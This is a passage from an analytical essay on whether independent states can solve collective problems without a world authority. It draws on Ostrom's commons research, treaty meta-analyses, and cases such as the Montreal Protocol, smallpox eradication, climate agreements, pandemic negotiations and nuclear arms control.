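8. Larger systems have several layers, each of which handles the problems of its own level.

She then compared 14 entries from her case studies. The six long-lived or otherwise robust systems had all the principles that applied to them, and none of the five failures had more than three. Alanya and two others came in between. Three groundwater basins near Los Angeles appear twice, with only two of the principles when overpumping threatened to ruin them and all eight after the users reformed the system.

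This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ostrom drew the principles from the long-lived cases, so those cases were bound to fit them. She also picked informative cases and says they were not a random sample.

Later reviews used many more cases. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás examined 91 studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported, though they split three of the principles in two. One split separated clear limits on who may use a resource from clear limits on the resource itself, since some herding peoples do well with flexible boundaries. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They found that rules suited to local conditions mattered everywhere, while the importance of some other principles depended on the resource. Clear limits on membership mattered more for fish that move about, and monitoring mattered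 more for forests and irrigation systems.

Studying more cases does not remove the problem of selection, because researchers can visit a system that has lasted 500 years but not the many that collapsed long ago and left no trace. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because neighbours who already trust one another will find it easier to hold meetings and keep fines low. The studies are strong evidence that a shared resource can survive without a ruler managing it, but we can't use them to estimate how often an average community would succeed.

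### From villages to states

Each of Ostrom's cases lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 users. The world has fewer states than Castellón had farmers, so the number of participants alone does not prevent her findings from applying to states. Applying them is harder because a government has to answer for what millions of people do and can refuse to join a treaty, whereas a village can usually outvote a member who objects. Some Swiss villages do require everyone to agree before they change the rules for their common pastures, and Ostrom reports that these villages adapted more slowly than the others when labour became expensive.

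She also left out cases in which one group can pollute another's surroundings without suffering the same harm in return. Climate change is partly such a case, because some of the countries that emit least suffer most. She warns that even among users who harm one another, powerful ones who profit from the existing arrangement may block reform. A small country that catches a great power breaking an agreement is in a much worse position than a crew at Alanya, which has the support of the other crews in the harbour.

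Communities also need time to work out their rules. Alanya's fishers took more than ten years, while Bostrom fears inventions that someone could use within days. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues listed rapid change among the obstacles to governing global resources, along with having only one planet to experiment on. If a village ruins its pasture, its neighbours can learn from the mistake, but nobody would be in a position to learn from one that destroyed civilisation.

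In two Japanese villages, enforcement depended on how much damage a single violation could do. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one village secretly cut more wood from the common forest than the rules allowed. Witnesses kept quiet because they knew their neighbours were desperate and thought the forest would recover, which it did. In the village of Shiwa, a severe drought tempted farmers to break the dikes and steal water. One break could have done great harm, so all the men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought emergency was over. An agreement on emissions can likewise tolerate some cheating, but a ban on weapons that could destroy a civilisation would need something like Shiwa's patrols operating permanently in every country.

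The most serious objection is that nearly all these communities lived under a state. Alanya's fishers gave a copy of their list to the mayor and the local police, and national law recognised their cooperative's role. The water users near Los Angeles settled their rights through the courts. Ostrom replies that outside authorities did little of the daily enforcement in her long-lived cases. That is a good answer to Hardin, who thought people would restrain themselves only if a coercive power made them. It is less helpful for a world of independent powers, because a state also keeps armed neighbours from taking a village's fishery, and nobody reliably gives states that protection.

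A state can also destroy a community's system for managing a shared resource. When Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, villagers who had looked after them for generations felt they had lost control and began to strip the forests. In 1978 the government started to return forests to the villages, with encouraging results. A world authority could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

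### Many centres of decision

Ostrom's answer to the problem of scale was polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make decisions and none is in charge of everything. Her husband, Vincent Ostrom, and two colleagues had used the idea in 1961 to explain how American cities could provide public services without one metropolitan government.

Near Los Angeles, groundwater users formed voluntary associations, negotiated water rights basin by basin, and created special districts for work that no single group could do. When a researcher returned years later, the arrangements were still working and the basins were in much better condition. In the Mojave Desert to the northeast, one agency tried to settle everyone's rights at once. The area had fifteen basins, some of them unconnected, but the agency treated them as one and dealt mainly with the largest users. Small users rebelled,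 voters tried to recall officials, and the agency suspended its lawsuit in 1974 with nothing settled. The Mojave was larger and more divided to begin with, so the single agency may not have been the main cause of the failure, but giving one body responsibility for the whole area did not solve the problem.

In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Ostrom applied the idea to climate change. She argued that cities, regions and firms don't need to wait for a global treaty, because many ways of cutting emissions also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Small groups can also build trust and test methods that others may copy. This fits the simulation by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which players in many overlapping groups learned to cooperate more easily than players in one large group.

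Critics point out that even many local efforts may not add up to enough. A factory may move from a strict region to a lax one, and places that do nothing still enjoy the benefits. Ostrom acknowledged both problems and did not think local action could replace a global agreement. Local benefits will motivate some of the necessary emissions cuts, but the rest are still hindered by the same free riding that keeps countries out of treaties.

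The California systems also had a court whose judgments everyone had to obey, which no group of states has. Within a country, polycentric governance can therefore rely on a final authority that rarely needs to act, but between countries it has to work without one. It also suits some problems better than others, since a city can reduce its own emissions whatever its national government does but cannot dismantle its country's missiles.

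## The record of treaties on shared global problems

States that share an atmosphere must rely on agreements with one another, without the higher authority that villagers sharing a canal can usually turn to when their own rules fail. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral et al., 2022) combined the quantitative research on whether such agreements work. On average, they performed as poorly as the title suggests, but the results differed greatly between problems.

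### What 224 studies found

The project took ten years. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Steven Hoffman writes that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated the effects of treaties. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, his co-author Mathieu Poirier explains that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties. The team published its planned comparisons beforehand in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely to have chosen them to suit the results.

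The studies measured different things, such as pollution, exports and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An estimated 20 percent cut in pollution with a standard error of 10 and an estimated 2 percent rise in exports with a standard error of 1 both have a Z-statistic of 2. The statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how large the effect is.

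Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and the sea, and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

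Trade treaties give each member a direct interest in whether the others keep their word, an advantage that other treaties mostly lack. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization have this interest because they exchange concessions. A government has no comparable interest in whether another government respects its own citizens' rights. Trade therefore resembles a repeated game in which a victim can answer cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation. This may be why trade treaties, according to Poirier, worked with or without an enforcement mechanism.

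In the other five fields, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results, unlike procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. This is surprising because information about cheating is very valuable in the models of repeated play. But reporting a violation may change little if no one acts on it.

The finding on enforcement seems to help Bostrom's case only slightly. Poirier and Hoffman give fines and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement, and independent states can agree to both. Penalties were also not assigned to treaties at random. Governments may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

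Smaller negotiating groups also did better. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries and suggests their members may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. This fits the models in which only treaties with very few members are stable, though small groups may also have chosen easier problems.

### Would states have acted anyway?

States choose which treaties to join, so a good record of compliance may mean very little. If a government has already decided to close its coal-fired power stations, it can promise to cut emissions and keep that promise without changing its plans. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little more than the states would have done without them.

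Hoffman and colleagues found that studies measuring a treaty's effect from the time of signing showed the largest effects. Those measuring it from ratification showed much smaller ones, and those measuring it from the date the treaty became binding showed none. They conclude that treaties work mainly through the contacts, publicity and pressure around the negotiations. But we would see the same pattern if governments tended to sign just after deciding to change course for their own reasons.

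Comparing countries that sign with countries that don't can also mislead because it mixes up the effects of a treaty with the effects of having a richer and more varied economy. *Insights from international environmental legislation and protocols for the global plastic treaty* cites a model of how 192 states responded to 22 environmental agreements. Dependence on a narrow range of exports, a sign of a weak position in the world economy, explained 60 percent of states' readiness to sign, while their ecological vulnerability explained none of it.

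A better method is to compare a member with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mix of non-members whose emissions followed the same path as the member's before the treaty. Suppose both start at 100, and ten years later the member is at 70 and the mix is at 90. The member's emissions are then 22 percent lower than expected without the treaty.

The London School of Economics reports a study that applied this method to three air pollution agreements. Ten years after the agreements, ratifying countries emitted 22 percent less sulphur dioxide than their synthetic counterparts under the Helsinki protocol, 18 percent less nitrogen oxides under the Sofia protocol and 20 percent less of a group of solvents and fuel vapours under the Geneva protocol. Game theorists had often predicted that free riding would make such agreements ineffective without enforcement. The method cannot fully rule out selection,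 because a government might have ratified just as voters began to demand cleaner air. Still, the result is good evidence that Hoffman's average does not apply to every environmental treaty.

International organisations may face a similar problem, since states can give them easy goals and then praise them for meeting those goals. Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (2026), therefore looked at pollution itself. He studied six environmental organisations and the countries they worked with from 2008 to 2018. When the organisations performed better, those countries had slightly less fine-particle pollution, even after he allowed for which countries had joined. Moving from the worst-performing organisation to the best lowered predicted pollution from about 26.3 to 25.5 units, or about 3 percent. Organisations freer from state control did better,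 which gives modest support for independent agencies, though the six are very different from a world government.

We need to look at individual cases to learn why states solve some problems and not others, because these averages don't show the reasons. For each case, we need to ask whether the problem was solved, what part any central authority played, and whether countries stood to gain enough to cooperate without enforcement.

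### The ozone layer

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Ozone blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The main cause of the loss was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. One country's CFCs thin the ozone layer for everyone, so protecting it, like protecting the climate, depends on countries' total effort.

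Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It was fairly modest at first, requiring rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Governments then tightened it several times, and *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports that they have banned nearly 99 percent of ozone-destroying chemicals.

The treaty used several remedies for free riding from the models. It would take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members and later stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers or customers. Members also had a selfish reason to apply these bans, because otherwise CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and undercut members' industries.

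Trade bans alone might not have persuaded China and India to join the Montreal Protocol, because their home markets were large enough to support their own CFC industries. Hundreds of millions of their people did not yet have refrigerators, and both governments objected to paying more for refrigerators without CFCs because of a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received billions of dollars from richer members.

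Rich countries were willing to pay because they had much to gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries did their part and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. The benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost even if the agency had overestimated them by a factor of 50, so the United States, at least, did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

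Phasing out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol cost little because they had good substitutes and made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. A small number of chemical companies produced CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling the replacements. Not all the substitutes were ready in 1987, when the treaty was signed, but companies had more reason to develop them once they knew that governments would restrict CFCs. The treaty therefore helped make its own terms easier to meet.

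No central authority forced anyone to comply. When Russia could not meet its deadline in the 1990s, other countries helped pay to close its factories. A more serious violation came to light in 2018, when independent scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. After other states put pressure on China, its government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Finding and stopping the violation took several years, but the delay did limited damage to the ozone layer.

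*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 197 states have ratified the treaty and none has left. Members stay because they prefer to, not because of the exit rules, which are almost the same as those of the Paris climate agreement. The treaty allows withdrawal after four years instead of three.

The ozone layer has not yet fully recovered, because old CFCs remain in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected a return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stay in place. Ozone-destroying substances over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

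The 2026 ozone hole was nevertheless the largest in a decade. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that it reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, mainly because of unusually strong winds circling the pole. Government scientists estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak levels. They expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, so one bad year has not changed the long-term outlook much.

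### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest contributor, unlike protection of the ozone layer. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in 1967, the disease was still spreading in about 30 countries and infecting more than 10 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. Janet Parker, a photographer at a British medical school, died of it the following year after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory. WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

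The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979. Countries where the disease was still spreading paid roughly two-thirds of this, and the rest came from abroad. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself, mostly on vaccination. It could have paid the entire foreign share and recovered the money within a year.

Even so, the campaign nearly did not start. In 1966 WHO's members approved a special budget of just $2.4 million a year by a margin of two votes. Many governments doubted that eradication was possible, and rich ones did not want to pay larger contributions. The campaign was often short of money afterwards. The bargain was good enough that no one had to enforce it, but someone still had to organise it and persuade governments that it would work.

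WHO did that job without any power to command governments. It set vaccine standards, sent advisers and counted outbreaks, while national health workers did most of the searching and vaccinating. The Soviet Union had proposed eradication in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine, and American experts led much of the work. The two governments were bitter rivals, but neither could gain a military advantage from smallpox surviving in Bangladesh.

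Coercion was more common within countries than between them. Health workers in parts of South Asia sometimes vaccinated people by force, which they could do because states had power over their own citizens. The campaign therefore shows that the world could do without a central authority, but not that individuals would all have cooperated voluntarily.

Smallpox was also easier to eradicate than most diseases. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, no animal carried it, and one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. Health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Polio, by contrast, usually causes no symptoms. Countries set out in 1988 to eradicate it by 2000, but it was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, partly because war and local bans kept vaccinators away from some children. A world government might have reached those children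 sooner, but it would have had to control territory that national governments could not.

The United States and Russia each still keep samples of the smallpox virus in a laboratory. WHO's members have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy them. The two countries were able to help eradicate the disease without trusting each other, but giving up the last samples would require each to believe that the other had no hidden stock.

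### Climate change

States have negotiated over climate change for more than thirty years without solving it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets that would together have cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Poorer countries, including China, had no targets.

The countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol for the whole period met their targets, some by buying credits from others. But this was partly because factories in Russia and eastern Europe had closed after the fall of communism, which had nothing to do with the treaty. The United States never ratified it, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto therefore shows that countries can comply with a treaty without achieving much.

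The Kyoto Protocol may have had some effect on industry. *International Environmental Agreement and Trade in Environmental Goods* used synthetic comparisons and found that Kyoto commitments raised countries' exports of environmental goods by 29 to 30 percent. Cleaner technology can also reduce emissions elsewhere, though exports are only an indirect measure of those reductions.

The Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent. But each country could negotiate an easier target for that period or leave the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing. This kind of enforcement is much weaker than the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol because it applies only to countries that agree to remain.

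The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal and Kyoto protocols in 2007. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer had estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. For Montreal, the estimated benefits were far larger than the costs. The Kyoto figures are now out of date, because many later estimates of the damage from warming are much higher and clean energy has become much cheaper. But the comparison helps to explain why the United States led the Montreal treaty and rejected Kyoto.

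In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025) describes the agreement's effect on emissions as uncertain.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares those goals with what countries are doing each year. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports its latest findings, from October 2026. Current policies would lead to warming of 2.8°C by 2100. If countries carried out their pledges and kept up similar efforts afterwards, the figure would be 2.6°C, and it would be about 2.1°C if they also met their additional net-zero targets. The cuts that countries have promised are much smaller than those needed to keep the rise above 1.5°C as small and brief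 as possible:

| Year | Cut needed, compared with 2025 | Cut if countries fully keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

Countries have pledged too little, and their policies fall short even of those pledges. The second failure is the smaller one, so an enforcer that only made countries keep their pledges would lower projected warming by just 0.2°C.

Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) explains why this drop does not show that emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose a little, and part of the offsetting fall came from a decline in wildfires. The difference between the two years is also smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

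Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that UNEP lowered its projection of warming in 2025, from 3.1°C to 2.8°C under current policies and from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully met their pledges. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and UNEP expected the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. By September 2025, only 60 countries, responsible for 63 percent of emissions, had submitted or announced new pledges for 2035.

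The United States has now formally left the Paris Agreement. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) quotes a co-author of the UNEP report who gives the withdrawal as one reason for the worse outlook, along with upward revisions of past emissions. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than those of any other country, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered. Emissions fell in India, Russia and the European Union.

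Since the United States withdrew from the agreement, the gap between countries' pledges and their policies appears to have narrowed, but mainly because UNEP no longer counts the American pledge, which the United States was not keeping.

Climate change is the clearest case in which independent powers have so far failed, and the cause is the free riding that the models describe. A central authority could address this directly by setting and enforcing a carbon price. But it would have to be willing to, and national governments with full power over their own emitters have often rejected carbon taxes because voters dislike them.

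### Charging for carbon at the border

The European Union is trying something close to a climate club. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have had to pay for the carbon released in making them. The charge follows the price that European producers pay for emission permits, and importers can deduct any carbon price paid abroad.

Suppose that making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, which Europe prices at €80 per tonne. At the full rate, the importer owes €160. If the exporting country charges €30 per tonne, it collects €60 and the importer owes Europe only €100. If it charged €80, it would collect the whole €160. Other governments therefore have a reason to introduce carbon prices, even if they don't care about the climate. The European Union is phasing the charge in until 2034, so the incentive is still weak.

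China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey, India and Brazil have been setting up their own markets. The European charge is probably one reason, although some of these plans predate it. Britain intends to start a similar charge in 2027.

Unlike the uniform tariff that Nordhaus proposed, the European charge applies to only a few goods, so it does little to reduce emissions from cars or homes in outside countries. An exporter may also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. But a charge that treats foreign and European producers alike is easier to defend under trade law.

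Outsiders have resisted the charge, although Nordhaus assumed in his simulations that they would accept it without protest. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2025. That year, the European Union also promised the United States more flexibility in applying the charge, as part of a wider trade deal.

A large power can also use trade penalties to prevent cooperation. In October 2025 the members of the International Maritime Organization met to adopt a carbon price for shipping. The United States threatened supporters of the plan with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The models show that penalties can keep countries in a treaty, but usually leave out the possibility that the strongest country will use penalties to keep others out.

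### Preparing for the next pandemic

Pandemic preparedness combines several kinds of public good. Detecting a new disease depends on the weakest contributor, and developing a vaccine depends on the best single effort. Between these steps, countries that find a dangerous germ share samples and genetic data, which companies elsewhere use to make vaccines.

This exchange has a commitment problem because the country with the outbreak has to hand over its samples first and can only hope to receive vaccines later. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not have afforded. In 2011, WHO's members negotiated a separate arrangement for influenza, under which companies that use the samples promise some vaccines or other help in return.

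After COVID-19, governments tried to reach a much broader agreement. The WHO describes the Pandemic Agreement, which its members adopted on 20 May 2025, as legally binding. But no country can sign and ratify it until the members finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that the members missed their original deadline of May 2026 and asked for up to another year.

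The main dispute is over the exchange of pathogen data for vaccines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines, because it would be very hard to hold an anonymous user to a promise.

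At the eighth round of talks, in September 2026, governments were still discussing which germs the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom an advisory group should report to. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that follows the talks, reports that some delegates saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. A ninth round ended on 13 November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

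The world would gain from preventing another pandemic like COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but countries would still have to agree on how to divide the vaccines and who should pay for them. A country that reports an outbreak may also suffer for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. Payments and guaranteed supplies could make reporting worthwhile, but only if countries trust the governments that promised them to deliver in an emergency, when those governments' own voters want the vaccines first.

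WHO would not be a central authority even if the agreement took effect, because the text explicitly denies it any power to order countries to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Hoffman has argued that his findings on enforcement apply directly to the pandemic talks, and governments that want the agreement to be effective should therefore push for penalties. But penalties might make fewer countries willing to join, and a disease could then start in one that stayed out.

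A world government would also have to decide who gets the first vaccines, and its regions might quarrel over them just as bitterly. But it could order laboratories to share their samples during the dispute. Independent states will have spent at least two years on the annex if they meet the new deadline, and the agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

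## The record of arms races and arms control

Arms control is a harder test for independent powers than eradicating smallpox or protecting the ozone layer, because a state that cheats may gain the means to destroy the others. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic weapons under a world authority. Few governments have come closer to proposing a singleton, but the plan failed within months.

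### The Baruch Plan

In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to a United Nations commission on 14 June, Bernard Baruch (1946) called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. It would control the supply of uranium and thorium, run all plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Governments could do safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence. Inspection would also be easier, because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one in a government's hands would not have to work out what it was for.

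The idea of the authority came from an earlier American report, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the report's drafters left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch added enforcement and insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the agreement, although the UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto a penalty. He thought there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

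The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have had a monopoly on one technology but not on force. Baruch left governments to settle the penalties and did not say who would carry them out. A serious penalty against the Soviet Union could have meant war between it and the other great powers. The plan therefore went far beyond an ordinary treaty but fell short of a singleton in the narrow sense.

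Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), states would have had three months to destroy their bombs. Governments would have considered how to check compliance only afterwards, and the veto would have stayed. Baruch, by contrast, wanted the United States to give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

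Each side proposed a sequence of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Neither country could rely on the other to carry out the remaining steps.

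Probably neither government wanted a compromise. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from his archive showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Americans did not consider concessions on the overall plan either. They were bringing their troops home quickly and saw the bomb as their answer to the Soviet army in Europe. The commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from going further.

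The failure of the Baruch Plan is good evidence for Bostrom's pessimism about independent powers. The American and Soviet governments knew what the bomb could do, and they still began a race that lasted four decades. But the plan was to create a central authority, and it failed because of the same distrust that the authority was supposed to overcome. Its failure is therefore also evidence that a singleton is not an available remedy.

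### Test bans and the spread of the bomb

Baruch told the commission that it had to choose between world peace and world destruction. What followed was a series of much smaller agreements.

The first ban on nuclear tests avoided the need for on-site inspections. By the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union said they wanted to end testing, but distant instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered no more than three. In 1963 the three governments banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. Testing moved underground and the arms race continued, though the ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and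 China until 1980.

A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested a weapon between the signing and the end of 2025. The United States gave up fairly little by not testing, because it had data from more than a thousand earlier tests and could expect its rivals to resume testing if it did.

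Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their soil.

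Kennedy was giving a warning, so the difference between his numbers and the outcome does not measure what the treaty achieved. Nuclear weapons are expensive, and many governments never wanted them. The United States protected its allies with its own weapons and heavily pressured South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member. Independent powers did slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but much of the enforcement came from a dominant state, as hegemonic stability theory predicts.

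The bargain is now under strain. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. SIPRI's director blames the nuclear powers for not moving towards disarmament, which was their side of the bargain.

### Seventy thousand warheads, then twelve thousand

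The two superpowers first limited their own missiles in 1972, under SALT I. The agreement froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated) estimates that the world total of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen 83 percent, to about 12,187, by the beginning of 2026.

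Most of the reduction in US and Soviet nuclear arsenals came in the 1990s. A 1991 treaty, START I, cut the two sides' long-range weapons. That same year, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. The Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was about to break up, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction the agreements caused and how much would have happened anyway. Kristensen and colleagues reject officials' claims that recent treaties deserve most of the credit.

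The total also includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. About 9,745 are available for military use, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this number rose in 2025 for the ninth year running.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons was New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

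Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor to the treaty. The six months passed without formal negotiations, and in late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained of the delay (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

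One obstacle to a new agreement is that the governments disagree about who should take part. President Trump wants to include China. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, at about 620 warheads by SIPRI's estimate. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has in its military stockpile today. Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, respects China's position but says Russia cannot ignore the weapons of Britain and France, America's allies.

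These demands could become impossible to reconcile. If the United States insisted on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on matching the United States, Britain and France combined, both could be satisfied only if China, Britain and France had no weapons. Two powers can settle for equality, but when there are five, each may count its possible enemies' weapons together, which gives some support to Bostrom's emphasis on the number of independent powers.

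Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they agreed nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no talks on reducing weapons. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The declaration repeated a pledge that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that pledge with helping to prepare the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991, so such a declaration can be a first step toward treaties. Meanwhile, SIPRI expects Russia and the United States to deploy more warheads.

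### What inspectors see

In arming, as in war, both sides could save money by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why states seldom do so. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere. But inspectors also see things they did not come to check, and someone who visits a base to look for banned missiles may learn how to attack it.

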